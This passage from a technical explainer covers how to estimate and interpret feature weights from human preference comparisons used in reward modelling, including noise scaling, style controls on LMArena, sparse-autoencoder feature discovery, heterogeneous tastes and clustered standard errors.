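The Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of logistic noise in annotators' choices. If the noise is s times that size, an annotator who values responses y₁ and y₂ at u₁ and u₂ picks y₁ with probability σ((u₁ − u₂)/s). If a feature adds w to the annotator's valuation, logistic regression estimates w/s. Doubling both the valuations and the noise leaves every choice probability the same, just as doubling both the reward and β leaves the tuned model the same.

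Consider two groups of annotators with identical tastes, one twice as noisy as the other:

| | True weight | Coefficient with s = 1 | Coefficient with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a drawback | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Each hedge | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.21 |

If two responses differ only in that one mentions a drawback, the consistent group picks the one that mentions it 65% of the time and the noisy group 57%. An analyst comparing the groups' coefficients would wrongly conclude that the noisy group cares half as much about drawbacks. The ratio of the weights is the same in both groups, with one mention of a drawback offsetting 1.43 hedges. Pooling the labels barely changes this ratio. If each group supplies half the labels and pairs differ in one feature at a time, the pooled coefficients are about 0.45 for mentioning a drawback and −0.31 for hedging, a ratio of 1.42.

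Inconsistent annotators have the same effect on the tuned model as a higher β. With β at 0.1 and other features held fixed, tuning against a reward model that matched the consistent group would raise the log-odds of mentioning a drawback by 6 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 400. If the reward model matched the noisy group instead, the increase would be 3 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

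Carelessness is only one source of noise. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, warned sociologists that anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the regression also counts as noise, even when it is unrelated to the features in the model. In linear regression an unrelated omitted variable does not bias the other coefficients, but in logistic regression it shrinks them, approximately as follows:

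estimated w₁ = w₁ × √3.29 / √(3.29 + w₂² × variance of the missing feature)

Here 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution and w₂ is the missing feature's weight. Mood checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each, in which the included feature's true weight was 1 and the missing feature had a variance of 1. When w₂ was 0.5, 1 or 2, the average estimate of the included feature's weight was 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61. The formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67. It understates the shrinkage because omitting a feature also changes the shape of the noise, which is no longer logistic.

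In another artificial example, Mood predicted university entry from IQ. The coefficient on IQ rose from 0.80 to 0.99 when she added sex to the model, although sex and IQ were uncorrelated. Similarly, if the coefficient on length in a model of preference data grows after the analyst adds a measure of accuracy, this does not prove that accuracy and length were confounded. Coefficients from two datasets can also differ even when the same people labelled both, because the responses in one may vary more in qualities that nobody measured.

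Mood notes that noise unrelated to the included features does not change the direction of an effect or the relative sizes of effects within one model. This holds when all pairs are about equally noisy. If s were 2 for the drawback pairs and 1 for the hedging pairs, the coefficients would be 0.30 and −0.42, and the ratio would be 0.71 instead of 1.43.

Social scientists have proposed several remedies for comparing groups. In a 1993 paper on consumer choice, Swait and Louviere suggested fitting both groups with one set of weights and a single factor for their relative noise, then testing whether separate weights fit much better. In the table, a factor of one half accounts for every difference between the groups' coefficients. If the noisy group's coefficients had been 0.30 and −0.40, no single factor would work, and the groups' tastes would have to differ. Allison's 1999 article, which Mood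 cites as an early warning, proposed estimating the difference in noise alongside the weights, assuming that at least one weight is equal across groups. If that assumption is wrong, every other comparison is off by the same factor. Neither method can distinguish a group that is twice as noisy from one that cares half as much about everything.

Another remedy is to compare changes in probability. In Mood's university example, adding sex to the model raised the coefficient on IQ but hardly changed the average predicted probability of entry at each level of IQ. Mentioning a drawback raises the chance of winning from 50% by about 15 percentage points in the first group of annotators and 7 in the second. These figures correctly describe how the groups choose, but still combine taste with noise.

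Buis (2015) answered Mood in *Logistic regression*, subtitled "Why we often can do what we think we can do". Much depends on what one wants to measure. Mood herself says that neither of her IQ coefficients is inherently wrong, since the smaller one describes the whole population and the larger one describes people of the same sex. An analyst who only wants to predict win rates in similar data can use the smaller coefficient, but it is a poor measure of how strongly any particular annotator cares.

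Comparisons without any noise would reveal less about the reward. A perfectly consistent annotator picks the better response every time, whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 10, so the choices reveal the order of the rewards but not their spacing. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise contain more information about the reward than noiseless ones, although they warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Most pairs are labelled only once, so the estimated size of a gap also depends on the assumed form of the noise.

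### Rewards for single tokens

So far each response has had one reward. We can also treat a response as a series of decisions, one per token, each with its own reward. The state at each step is the text so far, and the token rewards add up to the reward for the whole response.

Potential shaping is a way of moving reward between steps. Give every state an arbitrary number, called its potential, with zero for a finished response. Then add to each step's reward the potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose a response has three tokens and earns 0.8 at the end, and the potentials are 0.3 for the prompt, 1.0 after the first token and −0.5 after the second:

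| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Change in potential | +0.7 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Shaped reward | 0.7 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, so the total changes only by the potential of the prompt. This shift is a prompt constant, so it changes neither the comparisons between finished responses nor the tuned model. But the second token has a reward of zero in one version and −1.5 in the other, and we cannot tell which is right from evidence about whole responses.

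Skalse and colleagues prove how far this freedom extends for a Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's expected value. They obtain the same result for the policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. A KL-regularised model is a policy of this second type once β times the token's reference log-probability joins its reward, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, write the objective. (The β in Skalse and colleagues' paper is an inverse temperature, so it corresponds to one divided by the KL coefficient.)

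Only two kinds of change to the reward leave these policies unchanged. These are potential shaping and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. Rescaling the reward can change the policies because the theorem holds the temperature fixed. When a model generates text, the chosen token determines the next state, so only potential shaping is possible. Token-level log ratios, multiplied by β, are one shaped version of the reward.

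Conversations are different because the user's next message is uncertain. Suppose half of all users say thanks after a certain reply. A reward of 1 for each thanks and a flat reward of 0.5 for the reply then have the same expected value, so they lead to the same policy. If new users say thanks only 10% of the time, the first reward's expected value falls to 0.1 while the second's stays at 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward may depend on what happens next, inferring it in one environment can leave it almost unconstrained in another with different transitions.

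### Assuming the wrong model of choice

Every result about comparisons so far assumes that annotators choose according to total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this assumption for fragments of behaviour. They contrast partial return, the sum of the rewards within a fragment, with regret, which measures how far the fragment's decisions fell short of the best available ones.

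In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the fragment ends before the crash. In a second fragment, a car avoids a crash but loses some reward by scraping the wall. Partial return ranks the first fragment higher because that car has not lost any reward yet, whereas regret ranks the second higher. If people prefer the second fragment and an analyst assumes they are judging by partial return, the best-fitting reward may make scraping the wall look desirable.

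Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices made according to it suffice to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that partial return fails in three settings:

- **Choices without noise.** A gamble wins or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays 0. People who judge outcomes prefer winning to safety and safety to losing. They would have the same order if the prize were 9 or 11, although the gamble is worth taking only at 11.
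- **Tasks of varying length.** Adding a constant to the reward for every step cancels when two fragments have the same number of steps. But changing −1 per step to +1 turns a task of reaching a goal quickly into one of avoiding it.
- **Fragments of a single step.** The discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, has no effect on such choices, so they cannot reveal it.

Standard preference data for language models largely avoid this problem. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models of choice agree when both fragments start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, which describes two complete responses to one prompt. The models disagree again when annotators judge unfinished responses or one reply in a longer conversation, because the annotators may be judging where the response or conversation is heading. Comparisons of single replies also can't show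 how much a better later turn should make up for a worse reply now.

The evidence that people use regret comes from choices by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in a delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model did, but it assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true when annotators lack expertise.

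Nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without assuming how the two are related. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that learning the reward and the model of behaviour together, from the same data, always allows degenerate solutions. The assumption is easier to justify for a tuned language model because its developers chose the objective that links reward to behaviour, so the main doubt is whether training reached the optimum.

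### Features that never differ within a pair

If annotators compared only 50-token fragments, weights of +0.02 and −0.02 per token would fit their choices equally well, although the first rewards longer responses and the second rewards shorter ones. If every response in a dataset is equally polite, any weight on politeness fits the choices. WIMHF, a method for describing preference datasets, therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express.

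Software can hide the problem. A regression that penalises large weights will report a weight of exactly zero for politeness, which looks like indifference.

Features that always differ together cause a similar problem. Suppose that whenever only one of two responses has a list, that response is 40 words longer, and length never differs otherwise. If the list and the extra words together add 0.8 to the reward, the data fit a weight of 0.8 on lists and zero on length. They fit equally well with zero on lists and 0.02 per word, or with 1.6 on lists and −0.02 per word, so they don't determine even the sign of the weight on length.

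A tuned model can supply scores where such gaps exist, but those scores are not evidence of anyone's taste. For example, an analyst can write a rude reply and compare its log ratio with that of a polite one. At the exact optimum, the result would give the reward model's score for rudeness. If no annotator ever saw a rude reply, the network extrapolated that score from the replies they did see.

### A checklist for claims about rewards

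| Claim | Is it meaningful? |
|---|---|
| Annotators favour responses that mention a drawback. | Yes, if the feature varies within pairs separately from the others |
| Mentioning a drawback makes up for 1.43 hedges. | Yes, if the pairs behind both weights are about equally noisy |
| B's reward is 0.8 higher than A's for this prompt. | Yes, relative to annotators' noise; from a tuned model, only with β known |
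| Annotators care more about lists in coding answers than in recipes. | Only if they are equally consistent on both |
| This response has a negative reward. | No, because the prompt constant is arbitrary |
| This recipe has a higher reward than that legal answer. | No, unless annotators compared responses across prompts |
| One group cares twice as much about drawbacks as another. | No, without an assumption about their noise |
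| The second token earned −1.5. | No, without a rule for dividing reward among tokens |
| Annotators are indifferent to politeness because its weight is zero. | No, if politeness never differed within a pair |

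## Estimating feature weights from preference data and reading their size

Analysts usually estimate feature weights by logistic regression on pairs of responses. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the features in advance, or discover them from the data.
2. Measure each feature in both responses and subtract one value from the other.
3. Standardise the differences, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation, so that words and lists share a scale.
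4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the annotator's choice from the differences.
5. Translate the coefficients into odds, probabilities or trade-offs.

Many data files list the chosen response first in every pair. An intercept alone would then predict every choice perfectly, so the analyst has to shuffle the order within pairs or leave the intercept out.

### Reading a coefficient of 0.8

Suppose that using a list has a coefficient of 0.8 in natural units, before any standardising. Its exponential is the odds ratio, 2.23. If a response gains a list and nothing else changes, its odds of winning rise by that factor wherever they started. The effect on its chance of winning depends on the starting point:

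| Chance without the list | Odds without | Odds with | Chance with the list | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 20% | +10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.23 | 69% | +19 |
| 90% | 9 | 20.0 | 95% | +5 |
| 99% | 99 | 220 | 99.5% | +0.5 |

An odds ratio of 2.23 multiplies the odds of a win, not its probability, by 2.23. This raises a 10% chance of winning to about 20%, but a 90% chance only to about 95%.

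The average marginal effect expresses the same coefficient as a change in probability. The analyst calculates the change for every pair in the data and takes the mean. If a third of pairs start at 10%, a third at 50% and a third at 90%, the average is 11 percentage points. If every pair started at 50%, it would be 19. The preference for lists is the same in both cases, so the average marginal effect depends on the mix of pairs as well as on that preference. Dividing the coefficient by four gives a quick upper limit, here 20 points.

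The ratio of two coefficients gives the trade-off between their features. If the coefficients are −0.42 per hedge and +0.02 per word, one extra hedge cancels the gain from 21 extra words. Economists similarly divide by the coefficient on price to express preferences in money. Both coefficients must come from the same regression and be in natural units. With standardised coefficients, the ratio would compare a typical difference in hedging with a typical difference in length.

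Predicting what fine-tuning will do requires the coefficient rather than the change in win rate, because the coefficient is the difference in reward that tuning divides by β.

### Features named in advance

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression with one coefficient per model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know how much of a model's score came from presentation. They added four features to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that the left-hand model wins then become

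s_left − s_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where s is a model's strength, z is a difference in style and γ is the weight on it.

For length, they compute (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) and then normalise the result, rather than using the raw difference. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40 tokens. They also mention an alternative from the benchmark AlpacaEval, which divides the raw difference by its standard deviation and then applies the hyperbolic tangent to flatten very large gaps.

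Relative differences are not additive. Among responses of 20, 40 and 80 tokens, each doubling counts as 0.33, but the step from 20 to 80 counts as 0.60, not the 0.67 that the two doublings sum to. No score attached to single responses could produce these differences, so γ is strictly a weight in a model of comparisons, not in a reward. An analyst who needs a reward, perhaps to work out what tuning would do, can use the logarithm of length instead. When two lengths are close, the difference between their logarithms is almost proportional to their relative difference.

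The copy of *Does style matter?* on LMSYS's blog gives coefficients for three versions of the regression. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of each response to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. A language model classified the tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | Length and formatting | With emojis and tone added (2025) |
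|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

If the normalising step is the usual division by the standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.2381 means that one standard deviation of extra relative length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.27. In an otherwise even contest, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one standard deviation of extra headers raises it only to 50.7%.

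The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Responses with more lists tend to be longer, so without a separate length term, the list coefficient also reflects the preference for longer responses. The 0.111 weight is useful for predicting how well list-heavy responses do as models write them, while the 0.031 weight describes lists among responses of equal relative length.

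If each model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, it would be nearly impossible to separate a model's strength from the appeal of its length. The style weights therefore rely on variation that model identity does not explain. With all four controls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh. Li and colleagues warn that length may still be a proxy for unmeasured quality, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem.

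Chen and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.0039 for emoji. For tone, they report −0.0034 for very negative, −0.0428 for negative, −0.0258 for neutral, +0.0146 for positive and +0.0285 for very positive. Each response has exactly one tone, so adding the same amount to all five weights in natural units would change no prediction, and only the differences between tones can be interpreted. When Chen and colleagues removed the formatting features, the coefficient on very positive tone grew from 0.0285 to 0.0419, again because the features occur together.

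Standardising also makes the weights on rare features look small. Suppose that in 4% of pairs exactly one response has a negative tone. The difference is 1 or −1 in those pairs and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is about 0.2. A standardised coefficient of −0.04 then means that a negative tone lowers the log-odds of a response being preferred by 0.20, which takes its chance from 50% to 45% in an otherwise even pair. If the tone became more common and users' reactions stayed the same, the standardised coefficient would grow in magnitude.

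Researchers can also ask a language model to judge qualities that software cannot count. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. When a response otherwise had a 50% chance of being preferred, no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The features for matching stated and implied beliefs overlapped so much that the paper reported only their combined effect.

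Sharma and colleagues also placed a strong prior on every coefficient, centred on zero with a scale of 0.01. The log-likelihood has to improve by at least 24 nats to justify moving a coefficient from zero to 0.24, the value that raises a probability of 50% to 56%. A sample of 15,000 pairs can still reveal large effects, but the prior pulls small ones towards zero.

A rating of a named quality may partly measure something else. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, with a partial association of 0.09. A direct measure of informational density had an association of only 0.01 with the same perception. If a regression included perceived factuality but left out length, the weight on factuality would include some of the effect of length.

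### Features discovered from the data

Naming features in advance limits the analysis to preferences that somebody already suspected. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead extracts a short list of principles from the data, chosen so that a language model following them can reconstruct the annotators' choices.

A small set of discovered features can predict well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tests this by predicting which of two replies to an online post persuaded the post's author. A set of 29 features discovered by a language model reached 62.6% accuracy, and a subset of 16 chosen with a statistical choice model reached 62.1%. An older set of 3,205 hand-engineered features reached 63.8%. All three figures are uncertain by more than three points either way. Features that the language model proposed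 without seeing the data were among the best when only a few were used, but adding more of them soon stopped helping.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find features with a sparse autoencoder. Their method, WIMHF, converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a vector for how the two responses differ, but its coordinates have no readable meaning. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this vector from 32 features, about four of which are non-zero for an average pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does. This stage uses neither the prompt nor the annotators' choices.

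Using 32 features is a judgement call. With 128, the autoencoder for one dataset produced 72 distinct, describable features instead of 24, but larger sets did not predict choices better across the datasets.

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs for which the feature has large values and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with other examples until they have five candidate descriptions, then test each on 300 further pairs. A second language model marks which response in each pair fits the description better, or marks neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. They keep the best candidate if its fidelity is statistically significant after a correction for the number of features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with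 principal components, a standard way of compressing data.

With 300 pairs and 32 features, a description can pass this test with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The mean fidelity was 0.33, which corresponds to 11% of the variation. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read examples across the range of each feature. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) adapts the method to study what language models prefer when they act as judges. It tests descriptions only on pairs with large feature values, so a description could pass and still be wrong on pairs with small values.

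The last step is a regression for each feature j:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + b_j z_j + γℓ)

z_j is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both standardised. Because Movva and colleagues fit each feature separately, its weight b_j controls for length but not for the other features.

They write that a one-standard-deviation increase in z_j multiplies the log-odds by exp(b_j). It actually multiplies the odds by exp(b_j), which adds b_j to the log-odds. Taken literally, their version would mean that no feature could change the odds of an even contest, because its log-odds are zero and would stay zero when multiplied. With a coefficient of 0.8, a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature that annotators like would also lower a 10% chance to 0.7% instead of raising it to 20%.

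WIMHF reports its headline results as an average marginal effect, the change in win rate. It drops pairs in which the feature is zero and compares the first response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature with its predicted win rate when the other response has more. A change of −31 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and its opponent about 65.5%, so it is only 15.5 points below an even 50%. Sharma and colleagues measure from 50%, so their largest effect, 6 points, would be about 12 points on WIMHF's scale.

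### What WIMHF found in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five of the datasets, the discovered features reached 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.766. On LMArena, the features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, they captured only 30%, so even accurate feature weights would leave most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset unexplained.

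The last column of this table converts the published effects into approximate win rates:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Win rate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 59.5% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |
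| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% |

The effects cannot be added together, because each comes from its own regression. On LMArena, "refuses user's request" (−31), cautious and noncommittal framing (−21) and generic one-sentence refusals (−8) are separate features but overlap heavily, so a response with all three does not lose 60 points. Movva and colleagues also fitted the ten strongest features in each of five datasets jointly, along with length. Of these 50 features, 43 still had a statistically significant coefficient, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Most of WIMHF's strongest features therefore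 carry some information of their own, but the published effects come from the separate regressions.

Some effects depend on how a dataset's responses were generated. PRISM drew on 21 language models, whose responses to contentious questions differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment used one model and prompted it for diverse values, so its responses differ more in content. That model sometimes brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, for example by recommending rented clothes to someone who wanted elegant outfits. Movva and colleagues think this irrelevance explains the −34 better than indifference to the environment does, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn a general penalty on sustainability and apply it to prompts about the environment.

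To check the features, the researchers compared them with explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair of responses. Four randomly selected inactive features produced a match 33.3% of the time, so many of the matches are probably loose.

To allow a direct comparison, a language model labelled the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several features had effects that changed sign between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A developer who pools these datasets and fits one weight on jokes will get an average that describes none of them well.

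Because WIMHF assigns a feature value to every pair, developers can find the pairs behind an unwanted weight and change their labels. On LMArena, the strongest examples of the refusal feature were mostly pairs in which one model declined a toxic or sexual request and users voted for the model that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the new labels. The change raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's margin of error. The new labels reflect the researchers' view of what users ought to prefer, so weights estimated from them would no longer describe the preferences of LMArena's voters.

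### When the weight depends on the prompt

A coefficient is an average over the prompts in the data. Suppose annotators put a weight of −0.42 on each hedge in ordinary answers but +0.30 in medical ones. A regression with one weight for hedging gives roughly −0.28 if a fifth of the pairs are medical and about −0.06 if half are, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. An interaction term, which multiplies hedging by an indicator for medical prompts, would recover both weights.

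Agreement with the user depends on context in this way. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the claim that annotators reward sycophancy. They scored responses from three datasets on how far they agreed with the user, and noted whether the user's claim was valid. Overall, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of HH-RLHF pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on LMArena and 1.5 on Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF and LMArena gaps differ mainly because the two responses tie on agreeableness at different rates. When one response was more agreeable, annotators preferred it about 59% of the time in both datasets.

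The averages combine very different gaps for different kinds of claim. For valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 on LMArena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 on LMArena and −2.3 on Community Alignment. A positive weight on agreement could therefore mean that annotators reward accuracy, flattery or both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims might still learn to associate agreement itself with reward.

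In another example from LMArena, responses with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask models to insult them and vote for the model that does it properly.

Features with weak average effects can still matter in combination. In the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), sentiment and politeness each had a correlation with preference of at most 0.02 in absolute value, yet adding such features to a text-based model improved its rankings. WIMHF's regressions leave out the prompt, so they can't represent interactions with it. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that adding prompt–response interactions to the full embeddings raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

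### When annotators have different tastes

Averaging over people causes the same problem as averaging over prompts. If 70% of annotators like lists and 30% dislike them, a single positive weight will describe the dataset as a whole but misrepresent the 30%. In a random-coefficient model, each person has their own weight. The analyst assumes that these weights follow a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its mean and standard deviation.

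Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could run a regression for each annotator and then pool the coefficients, allowing for the error in each. The feature for prose instead of lists had a mean weight of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, by far the largest spread of any feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. Part of the spread may reflect differences in how consistently people choose, because less consistent annotators have coefficients closer to zero. But inconsistency cannot reverse a coefficient's sign, so it does not explain the annotators who prefer prose.

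They also used the spread to personalise predictions. For each annotator, they started from the average weight on prose and adjusted it using up to 16 of that person's conversations. AUC on the remaining conversations rose by as much as 1.1%. The gain is small, but the developer can choose which weights vary, for example by adapting formatting to a user but not political content.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a random-coefficient model to 85,257 votes from LMArena. Economists developed models of this kind to study demand for competing products. This one includes the site's option of voting that both responses are bad. For a user with given tastes, the probability of choosing response A is

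exp(u_A) / [1 + exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)]

where u is the value of a response to that user, built up from weighted features, and the 1 stands for rejecting both. The model averages these probabilities over the distribution of tastes.

Letting users reject both responses fixes the zero point of the value scale, which ordinary comparisons leave arbitrary for each prompt. A response with a value of zero is exactly as attractive as rejecting both. Comparing values across prompts still assumes that users apply the same standard to every prompt on average. If they expect more from a legal answer than from a recipe, the values of the two are not comparable.

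Caoui first fitted one weight per feature for all users and then let the weights vary. The last column below follows from the estimated normal distribution:

| Feature | One weight for all | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per standard deviation | +0.086 | +0.491 | 1.176 | 34% |
| Contains a table | +0.279 | +0.359 | 0.863 | 34% |
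| Contains an emoji | +0.135 | +0.161 | 0.810 | 42% |
| Model's benchmark score, per 10 points | +0.312 | +0.355 | 0.059 | 0% |

Nearly everyone prefers responses from models with higher benchmark scores, but people are divided on presentation. The exact share of people on each side depends on the assumed distribution of weights, since a normal distribution with a large spread always gives some people weights of the opposite sign.

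The estimated weight on length is almost six times as large when tastes can vary across users, and differences in taste can produce such a gap. Leaving aside votes to reject both responses, the random-coefficient estimates imply that a response one standard deviation (about 1,200 tokens) longer than its rival wins about 60% of the time. A response five standard deviations longer wins only about 65% of the time, because the third of users who dislike length reject a response that much longer almost every time. A single weight would have to be 0.39 to fit the first case and 0.13 to fit the second.

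The trade-off between tables and length also changes. With one weight for all users, a table counts as much as 3.2 standard deviations of length, or roughly 3,900 tokens. With the mean weights, it counts as much as 0.73 standard deviations, or about 880 tokens. Caoui cautions that the weight on length probably includes a preference for completeness and accuracy, which tend to need more words.

Another version of the model lets the average weights change with the prompt's content. Users valued complex wording in mathematics and coding but disliked it in most requests for practical guidance. Tastes varied more between users than between prompts for formatting and tone, but more between prompts for benchmark scores.

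Separating a person's taste from noise normally requires many choices by that person. Movva and colleagues checked their estimates of spread on annotators with at least 200 choices each. The LMArena data that Caoui started from contain fewer than 1.5 contests per recorded user, and for 2025 the site identifies users only within a session. Most of the evidence for differing tastes therefore comes from overall voting patterns that a model with a single set of weights cannot reproduce. As a result, the estimated spreads rely heavily on the assumed form of the model.

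## Testing whether a weight is reliable and causal

A regression on preference data produces a weight for every feature, including features that annotators don't care about. A weight may differ from zero because of sampling error, because the analyst searched many features and kept the one with the largest weight, or because the feature is correlated with something else that annotators like. Standard errors measure only sampling error. Re-estimating the weight on fresh data can show that it was a product of the search, but separating a feature's effect from the effects of whatever it is correlated with usually takes an experiment.

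### Sampling error

Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons exactly one response has a list, and that response wins 540 times. With no other features in the regression, the weight on lists is log(0.54/0.46) = 0.160. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is 1/√(1,000 × 0.54 × 0.46) = 0.063. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.036 to 0.285.

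The Wald test divides the weight by its standard error. Here that gives 2.53, which exceeds 1.96, so the test rejects a weight of zero at the 5% level. The likelihood-ratio test fits the regression with and without the feature and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. The result is 6.41, which is well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 and almost equal to the square of the Wald result.

The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests can disagree about rare features with strong effects. If a dataset has only 20 pairs in which one response is a refusal, and the refusal loses all 20, the best-fitting weight on refusal is minus infinity. Software typically reports a huge weight with an even larger standard error, so the Wald test is not significant. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × 20 × log 2 = 27.7, which is very strong evidence against a zero weight.

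Both calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, and in preference data they rarely are. All the pairs from one InstructGPT ranking, for instance, share a prompt and an annotator. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons come from 100 prompts with ten comparisons each, and outcomes within a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because lists suit some questions better than others. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of

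1 + (comparisons per prompt − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The standard error rises to 0.087, and the interval becomes −0.011 to 0.332, which now includes zero. The 1,000 comparisons contain about as much information as 526 independent ones.

Software can estimate this correction from the data. A robust standard error replaces the model's assumed variance with one calculated from the regression's actual errors. The basic version still treats every comparison as independent, so it would barely change the interval here. The cluster-robust version adds up the errors within each prompt before squaring the total, so errors in the same direction count for more. With fewer than about 40 clusters, it tends to be too small.

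To bootstrap an interval, the analyst draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, refits the regression, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting weights. Drawing single comparisons would reproduce the narrow interval, because it breaks up the groups that made the interval too narrow. The analyst should draw whole prompts, or whole annotators if the same people judged many pairs. Drawing whole annotators therefore matters far more for Community Alignment than for LMArena.

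When comparisons share both prompts and annotators, one can calculate the variance each way and combine them:

variance = clustered by prompt + clustered by annotator − unclustered

This version applies if each annotator judged each prompt only once. Clustering by annotator gives a standard error of 0.080, which brings the combined standard error to 0.100 and widens the interval for lists again, to between −0.036 and 0.357.

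### Features that survived a search

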